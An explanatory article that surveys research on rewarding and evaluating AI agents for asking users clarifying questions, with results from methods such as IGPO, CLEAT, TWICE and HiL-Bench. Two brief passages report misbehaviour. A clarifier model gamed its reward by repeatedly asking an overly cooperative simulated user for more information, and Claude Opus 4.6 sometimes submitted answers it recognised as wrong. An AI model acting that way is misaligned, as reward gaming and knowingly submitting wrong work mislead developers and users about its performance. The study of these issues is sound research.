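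IGPO may have struggled partly because it compares every turn with every other turn. The first search tends to raise the probability most because the agent starts with no evidence, so it looks better than later searches that were just as well chosen. Chen and colleagues instead compared each search only with searches at the same position in other rollouts. On the model where IGPO had done worse than GRPO, this raised the average from 44.9 to 46.3, about level with GRPO's 46.0. Questions to users could have the same problem, since the first useful answer often leaves less for later ones to add.

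In Dou's results, rollouts with a mostly correct answer had an average total score of 4.06 nats, compared with 2.10 for well-formatted rollouts with a wrong answer. This difference isn't necessarily causal because, as Dou points out, easier questions could produce both higher scores and more correct answers.

Adding the information score also kept Dou's training from collapsing. With GRPO alone, F1 reached 0.430 and then fell to zero. Every rollout got the same penalty for bad formatting, so all the advantages vanished. With the score added, F1 reached 0.518. Dou used groups of only two rollouts and ran each method once. Dou also suggests that any reward that varied between rollouts might have prevented the collapse.

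### Scoring the user's goal

In customer service, the correct result is usually a series of actions, not a short answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores a written description of the user's goal. It adds a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model, the "clarifier", to agents in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. After each tool call, the clarifier can ask the simulated user a question or stay silent. Training updates the clarifier but not the agent.

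If the goal consists of tokens $g_1,\ldots,g_L$, the reward is

$$R=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\Big(\log P(g_j\mid h,q,o,g_{<j})-\log P(g_j\mid h,g_{<j})\Big)$$

Asking nothing scores zero, so a question that lowers the likelihood of the goal scores worse than not asking. In one example, a customer wants to exchange black synthetic sneakers for grey leather ones and pay with a particular gift card. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange scored −0.05 because the reply contained nothing new. Asking for the payment method got the gift card's number and scored 0.65. That reply also described the old sneakers, a description that is also in the goal text, so the payment details may not account for the whole increase.

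In early experiments, the clarifier learned to exploit an overly cooperative simulated user. It kept asking whether there was any additional information, and the user kept revealing the next part of the goal. Deng and colleagues then trained it with a stricter simulated user that answers such questions with "No, that's all."

They trained the clarifier on retail tasks, then tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. These are the results with an 8-billion-parameter agent:

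| Clarifier | Retail success | Airline success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Rewarded by a language model that judges question quality | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Rewarded for the goal's likelihood after the reply | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Rewarded for the change in the goal's likelihood | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The last two rows are weak evidence that the reward should subtract the likelihood before the reply, though Deng and colleagues interpret them that way. During training, the clarifier generates several candidate questions from the same history, so the likelihood before the reply is the same for all of them and cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward. Subtracting it in the reward should matter only if the two versions treated silence differently, so the gap may come from that difference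 or from chance.

The results with other agents are more convincing. With the same trained clarifier, average success across five agents rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, and every agent improved on both retail and airline tasks. But the individual gains were small, and seven of the ten gains were equivalent to two tasks or fewer.

### Why information and value differ

Huang and colleagues give an example of a question that provides a lot of information but no benefit. A user's goal has two independent parts: $X$, the result of a fair coin toss, and $W$, a number from 1 to $K$, each equally likely, where $K > 2$. The agent earns 1 for predicting $X$ correctly, and $W$ has no effect on the reward.

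Learning $W$ provides $\ln K$ nats of information about the goal, while learning $X$ provides only $\ln 2$. If $K$ is 8, these are 2.08 and 0.69 nats. But an agent that learns $W$ still has to guess the coin toss, so its expected reward stays at 0.5, while learning $X$ raises it to 1. Ranking the two questions by information gain would put the question about $W$ first, even though its answer doesn't increase the expected reward.

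Whether the answer-likelihood test makes this mistake depends on which text it scores. Li and colleagues would score the correct answer, which is the value of $X$, so learning $W$ should earn nothing. Deng and colleagues would score the whole goal, so $W$ would earn more than $X$, apart from the adjustment for length. Deng and colleagues remove some irrelevant details by cutting descriptions of the customer's personality from the goal text before scoring it, but they keep every address and number in case the user mentions it.

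Even when only the correct result is scored, information can differ from value, because the logarithm gives large rewards for improvements that barely affect success. A reply that raises the probability of the correct result from 0.1% to 1% scores 2.3 nats, even though the agent will still almost certainly fail, while a reply that raises it from 50% to 100% scores only 0.69. Li and colleagues cap the score at 2 nats, but the first reply would still score almost three times as much as the second. IGPO's version would give these replies 0.009 and 0.5. If the agent answered at once by sampling from the model, those scores would equal its gains in success rate, at least for a one-token answer.

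The test also gives credit for answers that can't change a sensible decision. In the 70/30 example with a user who is right only 70% of the time, the question is worthless, but the reply still provides about 0.07 nats of information on average. And because the score doesn't depend on the stakes, settling an even choice between two seats earns as much credit as settling one between two medicines.

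An agent may also lack the skill to use the answer. When Deng and colleagues had the simulated user explain the whole goal in the first message, the 8-billion-parameter agent's average success rose only from 15.4% to 18%. Most of its failures had other causes, so even perfect questions could have prevented few of them. An answer can also come too late, as when the clarifier asked about a customer's budget after the agent had bought the upgrade. The reply clarified what the customer meant but couldn't affect the purchase.

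Huang and colleagues compared information with value directly during training. Their method, CLEAT, includes a small model that predicts how much each possible question would improve the agent's results, and it uses these predictions to choose which questions to try. In one experiment, they replaced the predictions with an information score: the average change in the log-likelihood of the user's true intent over a set of possible replies. The table shows average success over three seeds:

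| Task | No guidance | Guided by information | Guided by predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 56.2% | 61.0% | 63.7% |
| Puzzle explanation | 26.1% | 28.5% | 29.8% |
| τ²-bench Airline | 26.7% | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| τ²-bench Retail | 30.5% | 31.7% | 32.5% |
| τ²-bench Telecom | 22.8% | 20.8% | 24.9% |
| Requests with false premises | 57.3% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

Guidance by value did best on all six tasks. Guidance by information did better than no guidance on four tasks but worse on Airline and Telecom. Huang and colleagues suggest that informative questions may have used up turns that the agent needed for its tool calls, since both count towards the same limit.

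The Airline result is the clearest, with a gap of nearly 12 points and standard deviations of 2 to 3. On the retail and puzzle tasks, the gaps between the two kinds of guidance are about the size of the variation between seeds. The comparison also wasn't entirely even, because the value predictions came from a model trained on the results of real rollouts, while the information score used replies that a language model made up without knowing the user's goal. Some of the gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of information rather than from the difference between information and value.

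Huang and colleagues also trained agents with versions of Deng and colleagues' reward and IGPO. Across ten settings, agents trained with Deng and colleagues' reward outperformed those trained with ordinary GRPO in five, and the IGPO agents did so in three. Huang and colleagues adapted both methods themselves, so the original developers might have got better results. Still, rewarding answers for making the correct result more likely doesn't reliably produce an agent that succeeds more often.

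### Tasks with more than one correct result

The test can go wrong if a request has many correct answers and the developer scores only one of them. Unlike the query about the operating loss carryforward, which has one correct answer, a request to plan a weekend trip may have hundreds.

Suppose a user would be equally happy with flights A and B but can't take flight C, and the developer has recorded A as the correct result. The model starts by giving each flight a probability of one third. The agent asks a question, and the reply rules out C but makes B look more convenient. The probabilities are now 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The agent can no longer choose a flight the user can't take, but the question scores ln(0.2/0.333), or about −0.51.

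The developer can fix this example by adding the probabilities of all the acceptable results. The total rises from two thirds to 1, so the question scores 0.41. That works for a short list of flights, but nobody can list every acceptable itinerary, report or computer program. Even a single result can have many wordings, and the likelihood of a long text depends heavily on phrasing unrelated to the user's answer. Dou warns that the score may be noisy when the correct answer is long or ambiguous.

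Scoring the goal avoids having to list results, since one goal can allow many. But it brings back the problem of $W$, because the goal may include details that don't affect success. A developer could limit the text to the requirements the training environment checks at the end of the task, such as the latest arrival time and the maximum price. That would exclude most irrelevant details without favouring one acceptable flight over another. It would still require a known goal, so it would work with simulated users but not with real customers whose wishes nobody has written down.

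None of these versions accounts for what the agent could find out without the user. If an agent asks for an order number that its next database search would have shown, the answer may make the correct result much more likely, and the question will score well. Deng and colleagues tell their clarifier not to ask about anything the agent can look up, but their reward doesn't penalize such questions.

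## Would the agent have succeeded without asking?

Training logs can't show whether an agent would have succeeded without asking, because each rollout either contains the question or doesn't.

Comparing the tasks where the agent asked with the tasks where it didn't can make useful questions look harmful if the agent asks mostly on hard tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 80 easy tasks without asking and succeeds in 90% of them. It asks a question in each of 20 hard tasks and succeeds in 50%, but would have succeeded in only 30% without asking. Asking raised its success rate on the hard tasks by 20 percentage points and its total from 78 successes to 82, even though its success rate was 40 points lower on the tasks where it asked than on the tasks where it didn't.

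The misleading figure is the sum of two others:

$$50-90 = (50-30) + (30-90)$$

The first term on the right is the effect of asking, +20. The second is selection bias, −60, which reflects how much harder the tasks were where the agent asked. We can calculate only their total, −40, from the log. Logging a million more tasks would make that total more precise, but it still wouldn't measure the effect of asking.

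GRPO compares rollouts of the same task, which removes differences in difficulty between tasks, but the rollouts can still differ in other ways. If the agent asks only after its searches have failed, the rollouts with questions are the ones that were already going badly. If the agent asks in every rollout of a task, there are no rollouts without questions to compare them with.

Another option is to search the records for pairs of similar moments. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) did this in simulations of a robot that could call on a human teammate while exploring. It compared what happened after a person intervened with what happened when the robot carried on alone under closely matched conditions. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more after an intervention (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). But matching only accounts for recorded differences. With a simulated user,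 the developer can run the agent through the same moment twice instead of searching for a similar one.

### Running the same moment both ways

The paired-rollout test does this. In CLEAT, Huang and colleagues use it throughout training:

1. They stop at a history where the agent is still allowed to ask the user something, and keep the user's hidden goal as it is.
2. They draw up a list of up to six missing pieces of information, such as a travel date or a budget. Some benchmarks have predefined fields for this. Otherwise, a model whose weights stay fixed writes the list from the visible conversation.
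3. They pick one or two items and put each to the simulated user in a fixed form of words, such as "Could you tell me: the travel date?" The question and answer join the history, and the agent finishes the task.
4. They go back to the same history and let the agent finish the task without the inserted question.
5. They subtract the mean reward of the rollouts without the inserted question from the mean reward of the rollouts with it.

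If $K_q$ rollouts include question $q$ and $K_0$ don't, the estimate is

$$\hat g(h,q) = \frac{1}{K_q}\sum_{k=1}^{K_q} U_{q,k} - \frac{1}{K_0}\sum_{j=1}^{K_0} U_{0,j}$$

For example, if the agent succeeds in both rollouts with the answer and in one of two without it, the estimate is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The estimate equals the policy-relative value when averaged over many repetitions and over the goals that fit the history. This requires the developer to set the number of rollouts before seeing any results, rather than adding more until the question looks good.

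Because the wording is fixed, the test measures whether a piece of information was worth asking for, but not whether the agent would have phrased the question well. To judge the agent's own question, a developer can keep its exact words in one branch and restart the other from just before the agent asked it.

Both branches should also have the same hidden goal. Suppose half the users who might send a given request want a simple trip that the agent always books correctly, and the other half want a complicated one that it always gets wrong, so asking makes no difference. Every comparison correctly gives zero if the branches share a goal, but if each branch's user is chosen separately, a quarter of the comparisons give +1 and a quarter give −1, only because one user wanted an easier trip. These errors cancel out over many comparisons but make each one much less reliable. Choosing new goals while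 ignoring the history is worse, because a new goal may contradict something the user has already said, and the resulting errors may not cancel out. Keeping the goal from the episode that produced the history avoids both problems.

The "Vine" variant of TRPO, a 2015 reinforcement learning method, reran episodes from the middle, but few training environments at the time could return to an intermediate state. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues pointed out in *VinePPO* (2024) that this is easy when a language model works on a text problem, because the developer can feed the partial text back in. They let a model continue from each step of a mathematical solution, nine times by default, and credited the step with the change in the average success rate. Most steps changed the model's chance of success little or not at all. Each training iteration took longer than with PPO, but the method matched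 PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. CLEAT makes the same kind of comparison, with a question to the user in place of a reasoning step.

If the agent uses tools, the developer has to copy the database, files and other parts of the environment as well as the agent's text. Otherwise, a reservation the agent cancels in one branch would still be cancelled when the other branch starts.

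### What "without asking" can mean

In CLEAT's comparison branch, the agent can ask questions, including the one being tested. A developer could instead forbid it from asking questions, which can give very different results.

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time if it learns the user's deadline and 40% of the time if it doesn't. Without an inserted question, it asks about the deadline in 80% of rollouts, so its success rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Inserting the question raises that rate by only 0.1. If the agent isn't allowed to ask, its success rate is 0.4, and learning the deadline raises it by 0.5.

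The 0.1 figure measures whether pushing the agent to ask at this point would help, and the 0.5 figure measures how much the agent depends on the information. If the agent learns through training to ask about the deadline every time, the first figure falls to zero while the second stays at 0.5. A developer who read the zero as proof that the question was useless, and penalized it, would be training the agent to stop asking a useful question.

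Telling the agent not to ask questions changes the prompt, and the agent may react to the instruction itself, much as it may react to a placeholder in the masked-answer test. A cleaner way to forbid questions is to leave the prompt alone and regenerate the agent's next step whenever it is a question. The developer can apply the ban to one question, the rest of the rollout, or the whole task (a no-question run).

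*TACO* (2026) judges tool calls with a comparison that takes less compute. It subtracts the reward for the answer available just before the call from the reward for the answer the agent gives after it. The difference is positive if the call turned a wrong answer into a right one and negative if it did the reverse. Both answers come from the same rollout, so the agent doesn't have to redo the rest of the task.

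Applied to questions, this method would compare asking with answering immediately. If the agent could have found the fact with one more search, the comparison would overstate how much it needed the user. It would also credit the question with any useful reasoning the agent did afterwards, as *TACO* acknowledges for tool calls. The method suits tasks that end in a single answer, because an agent halfway through a ten-step booking has no finished result to score.

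### How noisy one comparison is

Each branch's result depends partly on luck. If single rollouts with and without the question have variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$, the variance of the estimate for a given history and goal is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{K_q} + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{K_0}$$

The outcome of a rollout that succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise fails has variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. With two rollouts per branch and success rates near one half, the estimated difference between the branches has a variance of about 0.25/2 + 0.25/2 = 0.25. The standard error is the square root of that, about 0.5, which is larger than the effect of most questions.

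In the hard tasks from the start of this section, asking raised the success rate from 30% to 50%. With two rollouts per branch, the estimated effect can only be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so it can't equal the true value of 0.2. The estimate would be positive 47% of the time and zero 36% of the time. The other 17% of the time it would be negative, making a useful question look harmful. The developer would need about 46 rollouts in each branch for the true effect to be twice the standard error.

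CLEAT uses even fewer rollouts for some questions. At a typical history, it runs two without an inserted question, two with one question and one with another. If success rates are near one half, the estimated benefit of the question with only one rollout has a standard error of about 0.61. Both questions are compared with the same two rollouts without an inserted question, so if those happen to go badly, both questions look better than they are. This shared error cancels when the developer compares the questions with each other, but not when the developer decides whether to ask at all.

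A single comparison is therefore almost useless as a label for any one question. But averaging over 100 questions reduces the standard error from 0.5 to 0.05, which is precise enough to show whether an agent's questions help overall, or whether questions about deadlines help more than questions about airlines.

The developer can also remove some of the effect of chance on the comparison. A language model picks each token partly at random, so two rollouts can diverge even when the decision under test makes no difference. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with TWICE, which uses the same random numbers in both branches after that decision. The two rollouts will then often continue identically and get the same result. This multiplies the variance of the estimate by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two branches' results.

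To see how often different methods got the direction of an effect wrong, Surio and colleagues used 128 rollouts each to estimate the true effects of 1,036 decisions. Among decisions with an effect of at least 0.05, these were the error rates:

| Method | Credit with the wrong sign |
|---|---|
| GRPO, which scores whole rollouts | 31.8% |
| One ordinary comparison per decision | 21.7% |
| VinePPO with two rollouts per state | 18.6% |
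| TWICE, with shared random numbers | 6.9% |

The average correlation was 0.57, which would reduce a standard error of 0.5 to about 0.33. But it fell from 0.72 for decisions that made almost no difference to 0.21 for the most important ones. The method is therefore better at recognizing useless questions than at measuring how much a good one helped, because a good answer makes the two rollouts diverge. It also works best when tools respond the same way each time. A simulated user is a language model too, so the developer would have to reuse its random numbers as well as the agent's.

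Even with the same random numbers, a model can produce different text. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, tested the effect of swapping single words in solutions to school mathematics problems, at points where the model was nearly undecided. Repeating the same requests with the same random seeds changed the sign of 9% to 23% of the estimated effects, mostly between zero and a nonzero value. Rounding differences caused these changes, because rounding depends on how the software groups requests for processing. Making the model reprocess the text from the beginning, instead of resuming from its saved internal state, changed the sign of another 14% to 28%.

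These errors had no consistent direction, so averages are still usable. They disappeared when Matteson switched to software whose rounding doesn't depend on the grouping. The percentages may not apply to questions, because a user's answer changes a rollout much more than a single word does, but they are another reason not to trust a single comparison.

### Predicting the value of a question

CLEAT deals with the noise by training a small model to predict the estimates. The predictor takes in a history $h$ and a piece of information $z$ that the agent could ask for, and outputs a predicted gain $f(h,z)$. Training minimizes the squared difference between prediction and estimate:

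$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(h_i,z_i)-\hat g_i\big)^2$$

The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the labels for a given input. If similar questions in similar situations get labels of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the best prediction for them is 0.25. The predictor can therefore learn from labels that are almost useless individually, provided it can identify which situations are alike. Its input doesn't include the user's hidden goal, so its predictions average over all the users who might have said the same things.

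Qwen3-4B, the original language model with its weights fixed, converts the last 1,536 tokens of the history into one list of numbers and the piece of information into another. The predictor compresses each list to 128 numbers and multiplies the two compressed lists element by element. A final layer then computes one predicted gain from 385 numbers: the two compressed lists, their product, and the number of turns left in the episode. The predictor has about 0.67 million trainable parameters, compared with the language model's 4 billion.

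Huang and colleagues first train the predictor on 320 rollouts from 64 histories, before the agent has learned anything. Each training step then adds rollouts from 16 more histories and uses them to update both the predictor and the agent. The predictions influence which questions the agent tries next, and a correction keeps this from distorting the agent's training. The method chooses one of the two questions at each history without regard to its predicted value, so that a useful question can still be tried when the predictor underestimates it.

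Such predictions may be inaccurate. PPO also uses a small learned model to estimate how well a rollout will turn out, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found that for most of training this model did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. In CLEAT, a poor prediction mainly wastes rollouts on the wrong questions. It does limited damage during training because the agent's rewards come from real rollouts, not the predictor.

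After training, there are no paired rollouts to correct a mistake. The agent asks the question with the highest predicted gain if that gain is above zero. Otherwise it continues without asking, and the predictor has no further effect. A threshold of zero makes sense if the reward already includes a penalty for bothering the user. But many benchmarks don't penalize questions, and CLEAT then adds no penalty of its own, so a predicted gain of 0.001 is enough to interrupt someone.

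When Huang and colleagues removed the predictor after training and let the agent choose from the same list of questions by its own preferences, average scores fell on all six tasks they tested. The drops ranged from 0.4 to 6.1 percentage points, and the smallest were well within the variation between runs. This is the best evidence that the predictions are useful, but it is indirect because it measures the agent's success rather than the accuracy of the predictions.

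### Why old estimates go out of date

As the earlier booking example showed, a question's value changes as the agent learns. When training changes the agent from $\pi_t$ to $\pi_{t+1}$, the change in value is

$$g_{\pi_{t+1}}-g_{\pi_t} = \big(Q^{\pi_{t+1}}-Q^{\pi_t}\big)-\big(V^{\pi_{t+1}}-V^{\pi_t}\big)$$

The first bracket is the improvement in the agent's results after asking, and the second is the improvement when it proceeds on its own.

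Huang and colleagues give an example of each kind of improvement. In one, a user wanted a Python script to calculate an average from a data file but didn't say which column to use. The untrained agent wrote a script that always used the first column. The trained agent wrote one that lets the user select a column by name, so there was less to gain from asking. In the other, a user planning a trip said they wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained agent searched for that exact phrase, and the search failed. The trained agent understood the phrase and found a suitable itinerary, so the same answer became more useful. These two hand-picked cases illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

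To test whether the predictor needs to keep up with these changes, they froze it after its initial training while the agent went on learning. They updated it once more before the final evaluation, so any difference in scores had to come from the guidance it gave during training. Freezing it lowered average scores on all six tasks, by 1.27 to 6.70 percentage points. The largest drop was on τ²-bench Airline, from 35.0% to 28.3%, and the smallest was on Telecom, from 24.9% to 23.7%. With three runs per version, the Telecom difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The drop across all six tasks is more convincing than the drop on any one of them.

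This experiment doesn't prove that the frozen predictor did worse because the values changed. It learned from only 64 histories, while the updated predictor kept receiving new data and may have been better trained. A fairer comparison would give another predictor just as much new data, but from the original, untrained agent. If that predictor still did worse than the updated one, outdated values would be the likely explanation.

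Even CLEAT's regular updates lag slightly behind the agent, because the predictor learns from rollouts by the current agent and its predictions then guide the next version. One training step probably changes the agent too little for this to matter much. Huang and colleagues also update the predictor one last time with new rollouts from the finished agent, but that update uses only 16 histories, which provide at most 32 noisy labels.

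### Did the comparisons produce better agents?

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with CLEAT and compared it with 13 alternatives, including GRPO, fine-tuning on demonstrations, and training with the information-based rewards described in earlier sections. CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings:

| Task | GRPO | Best alternative | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 42.3% | 50.5% (demonstrations) | 63.7% |
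| Puzzle explanation | 29.0% | 29.0% (GRPO) | 29.8% |
| Finding out unstated details (points) | 196.4 | 200.0 (ambiguity threshold) | 209.2 |
| Twenty questions | 54.9% | 54.9% (GRPO) | 57.7% |
| τ²-bench Airline | 24.3% | 33.3% (uncertainty threshold) | 35.0% |
| τ²-bench Retail | 27.5% | 30.0% (InfoPO) | 32.5% |
| τ²-bench Telecom | 24.2% | 24.2% (GRPO) | 24.9% |
| Judging whether a request is complete | 66.1% | 77.5% (demonstrations) | 84.0% |
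| Requests with missing information | 39.7% | 46.3% (InfoPO) | 48.4% |
| Requests with false premises | 58.7% | 60.2% (InfoPO) | 61.3% |

The gains on travel planning and on judging whether a request is complete are large compared with the variation between runs. On puzzles and Telecom, CLEAT and GRPO score about the same. Neither the agent nor the predictor had trained on Twenty Questions or on finding out unstated details, so the higher scores on those tasks suggest that some of what they learned carries over to new kinds of conversation.

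CLEAT differs from ordinary GRPO in several ways, including its paired comparisons and the ready-made list of things to ask about that it gives the agent. To separate their effects, Huang and colleagues gave a GRPO agent the same list and the same number of rollouts per history. Its travel score rose only from 42.3% to 44.8%, while the unguided CLEAT agents from the previous section, which trained on paired comparisons, scored 56.2%. On judging whether a request is complete, the GRPO agent with the list scored 70.0% and the paired-comparison agents scored 79.0%. On requests with false premises, however, the GRPO agent scored slightly higher, at 59.2% compared with 57.3%. The predictor also helped the paired-comparison agents choose questions in the final evaluation, so it may account for part of their advantage.

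Paired comparisons have also improved agents that don't question users, so CLEAT's gains are less likely to come from something peculiar to its benchmarks. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) copies a programming environment partway through a task, tries other continuations, and assigns credit by the differences in reward. Agents trained this way solved 36.2% of 500 software problems, compared with 33.3% for GRPO given the same computing time. On seven question-answering benchmarks, Surio and colleagues raised a 3-billion-parameter search agent's average score from GRPO's 37.4% to 40.3% with ordinary comparisons and to 42.7% with shared random numbers. Doubling GRPO's rollouts raised the average only to 38.1%, so extra computation alone explains little of the gain.

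*RICE-PO* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that returns only to the search queries whose wording the agent was least certain about, generates alternatives from the same history, and scores each by how highly the search engine ranks relevant documents. On the retrieval benchmark BRIGHT, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 27.5 with RICE-PO, compared with 25.0 with GRPO, and a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 37.8, compared with 36.4. Choosing uncertain moments worked better than choosing random ones on nine of 12 tasks. But RICE-PO compares queries only with each other, not with skipping the search. An equivalent method for a user-facing agent would show which question to ask, but not whether to ask one at all.

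Huang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The agent's guided questions can only come from the prepared list and follow the fixed wording, so if the list omits the deadline, the test cannot show that asking about it would have helped. Users were simulated in both training and evaluation, and one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, played the users and also did the grading wherever a benchmark needed a model as judge. It is unknown how well the agents would do with real people, or with people who change their minds.

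The method also needs several rollouts from the same history and goal, which a live conversation can't provide. A developer could still remove the selection bias by blocking a random half of the questions a deployed agent is about to ask and comparing the results. In the example with 20 hard tasks, this would compare 50% with 30% instead of 50% with 90%. It would give only an average over many users, and the agent would have to guess for real customers, which may be acceptable for restaurant suggestions but not for deleting files.

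## Can the need for a question be settled in advance for each task?

A developer who relies on paired rollouts has to rerun the agent for every question. The developer can instead build or label the tasks to establish before training which ones require a question, and then score each question just by checking it against the task's label.

The data company Scale AI took this approach in HiL-Bench, a benchmark presented in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from tasks that models could already do and had people remove or muddle some of the information. Half of the 300 tasks involve changing software and come from the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, and the other half involve writing SQL database queries and come from the benchmark BIRD. Each task has three to five gaps, 1,131 in all.

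### Planting the gaps

About 42% of the gaps are missing facts, such as the cutoff for "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics about northern California schools that names schools in southern California.

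Many gaps become visible only once the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

The annotators rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as port 8080 or three retries. They also made sure that each gap's answer appeared nowhere in the task's files and didn't reveal the answer to another gap.

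Each task then had to pass two automatic checks. Models could succeed at most 5% of the time without asking a question, which showed that the task required one. At least one model had to succeed about 90% of the time when given all the missing information, which showed that the lack of information was the main obstacle.

The 5% check covers whole tasks, so it can't show that every gap in a task requires a question. If an agent could always guess three of a task's four gaps but guessed the fourth only 5% of the time, the task would still qualify. HiL-Bench relies on its human reviewers to judge individual gaps. A developer could check a single gap by filling in the others and running the agent without letting it ask.

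### Scoring questions against a list

The agent asks questions through a tool that uses Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with fixed weights, to compare each question with the task's list of gaps. If the model matches the question to a gap, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question", so a useful question can get this reply if the model fails to match it.

Trinh and colleagues then compute two figures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that were relevant, and recall is the share of the gaps that the agent's questions filled. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

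$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The harmonic mean is low whenever either figure is low. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent fills four of them with 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. If it had filled the same four gaps with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%.

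The formula also implies a rule for when to ask. If an agent has asked $n$ questions about a task with $m$ gaps, and $k$ of those questions each filled a different gap, then

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2k}{n+m}$$

Asking one more question raises Ask-F1 on average if the question's chance of filling a new gap is more than half the current Ask-F1. An agent with an Ask-F1 of 60% should ask any question with more than a 30% chance of filling a new gap. This rule doesn't account for how much each answer matters. That is reasonable in HiL-Bench, where one unfilled gap makes the result wrong, but not in tasks where some details matter much more than others.

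Ask-F1 also ignores timing. A question counts in full even if the agent asks it after acting on a guess, or ignores the answer.

### How models did

Trinh and colleagues tested models under three conditions: without any way of asking, with every gap filled in from the start, and with the asking tool. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded, a measure known as pass@3. Without the tool, pass rates were close to zero. These are the results for the other two conditions:

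| Model | Passed, gaps filled | Passed, could ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
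| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The models failed in different ways. On database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one question per task and missed most of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 6.6 and found many more gaps, but nearly two thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway.

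Pass rates are low partly because an agent has to fill every gap. If it had a 61% chance of filling each of four gaps, independently of the others, it would fill all four in only 14% of attempts.

Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3, Grok 4.7 at 76.0 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3. These scores appear to be pass@3 percentages, but they aren't comparable with those in the paper. Claude Opus 4.6 has a score of 38.3 on the leaderboard, but its combined pass rate in the paper was 24%. Even so, the best leaderboard scores are about twice Claude Opus 4.6's score there.

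The newer models may be asking better questions, or they may be better at guessing the missing information. Running them again without the asking tool would help distinguish these explanations.

The instructions and software around a model also affect its score. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding agents. With stronger instructions to ask and an additional tool for asking questions, OpenAI's Codex improved from 7% to 53%, but Anthropic's Claude Code only from 3% to 15%.

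Codex's instructions in that test told it not to settle for implicit answers found in the code. This rule suits HiL-Bench, because the code never contains the missing answers. In an ordinary project, it would lead the agent to ask people about things it could have looked up. HiL-Bench would reveal little of this problem. Irrelevant questions do lower precision, but every task has at least three gaps, so the right number of questions is never zero.

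### Rewarding an agent for finding the gaps

Trinh and colleagues also used the list of gaps to train a model. Ask-F1 provides only one number at the end of a rollout, so they replaced it with a reward that responds to each question:

$$R = 0.3\,n_{\text{hit}} - 0.1\,n_{\text{miss}} + \frac{m_{\text{found}}}{m}$$

Here $n_{\text{hit}}$ is the number of questions that target an unfilled gap, $n_{\text{miss}}$ is the number that are irrelevant or ask again about a filled gap, and $m_{\text{found}}$ is the number of gaps found out of $m$. The penalty for repetition prevents an agent from raising its precision by repeating a relevant question, which is possible under Ask-F1.

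In a task with four gaps, finding another one adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 to the reward, while a miss subtracts 0.1. A question is therefore worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap, which encourages a cautious model to ask more. But a model whose early questions find gaps less often than that would get a higher reward by asking none. Trinh and colleagues meant to prevent this by setting the last term to zero when the agent finds no gaps. The term is already zero in that case, so this rule has no effect.

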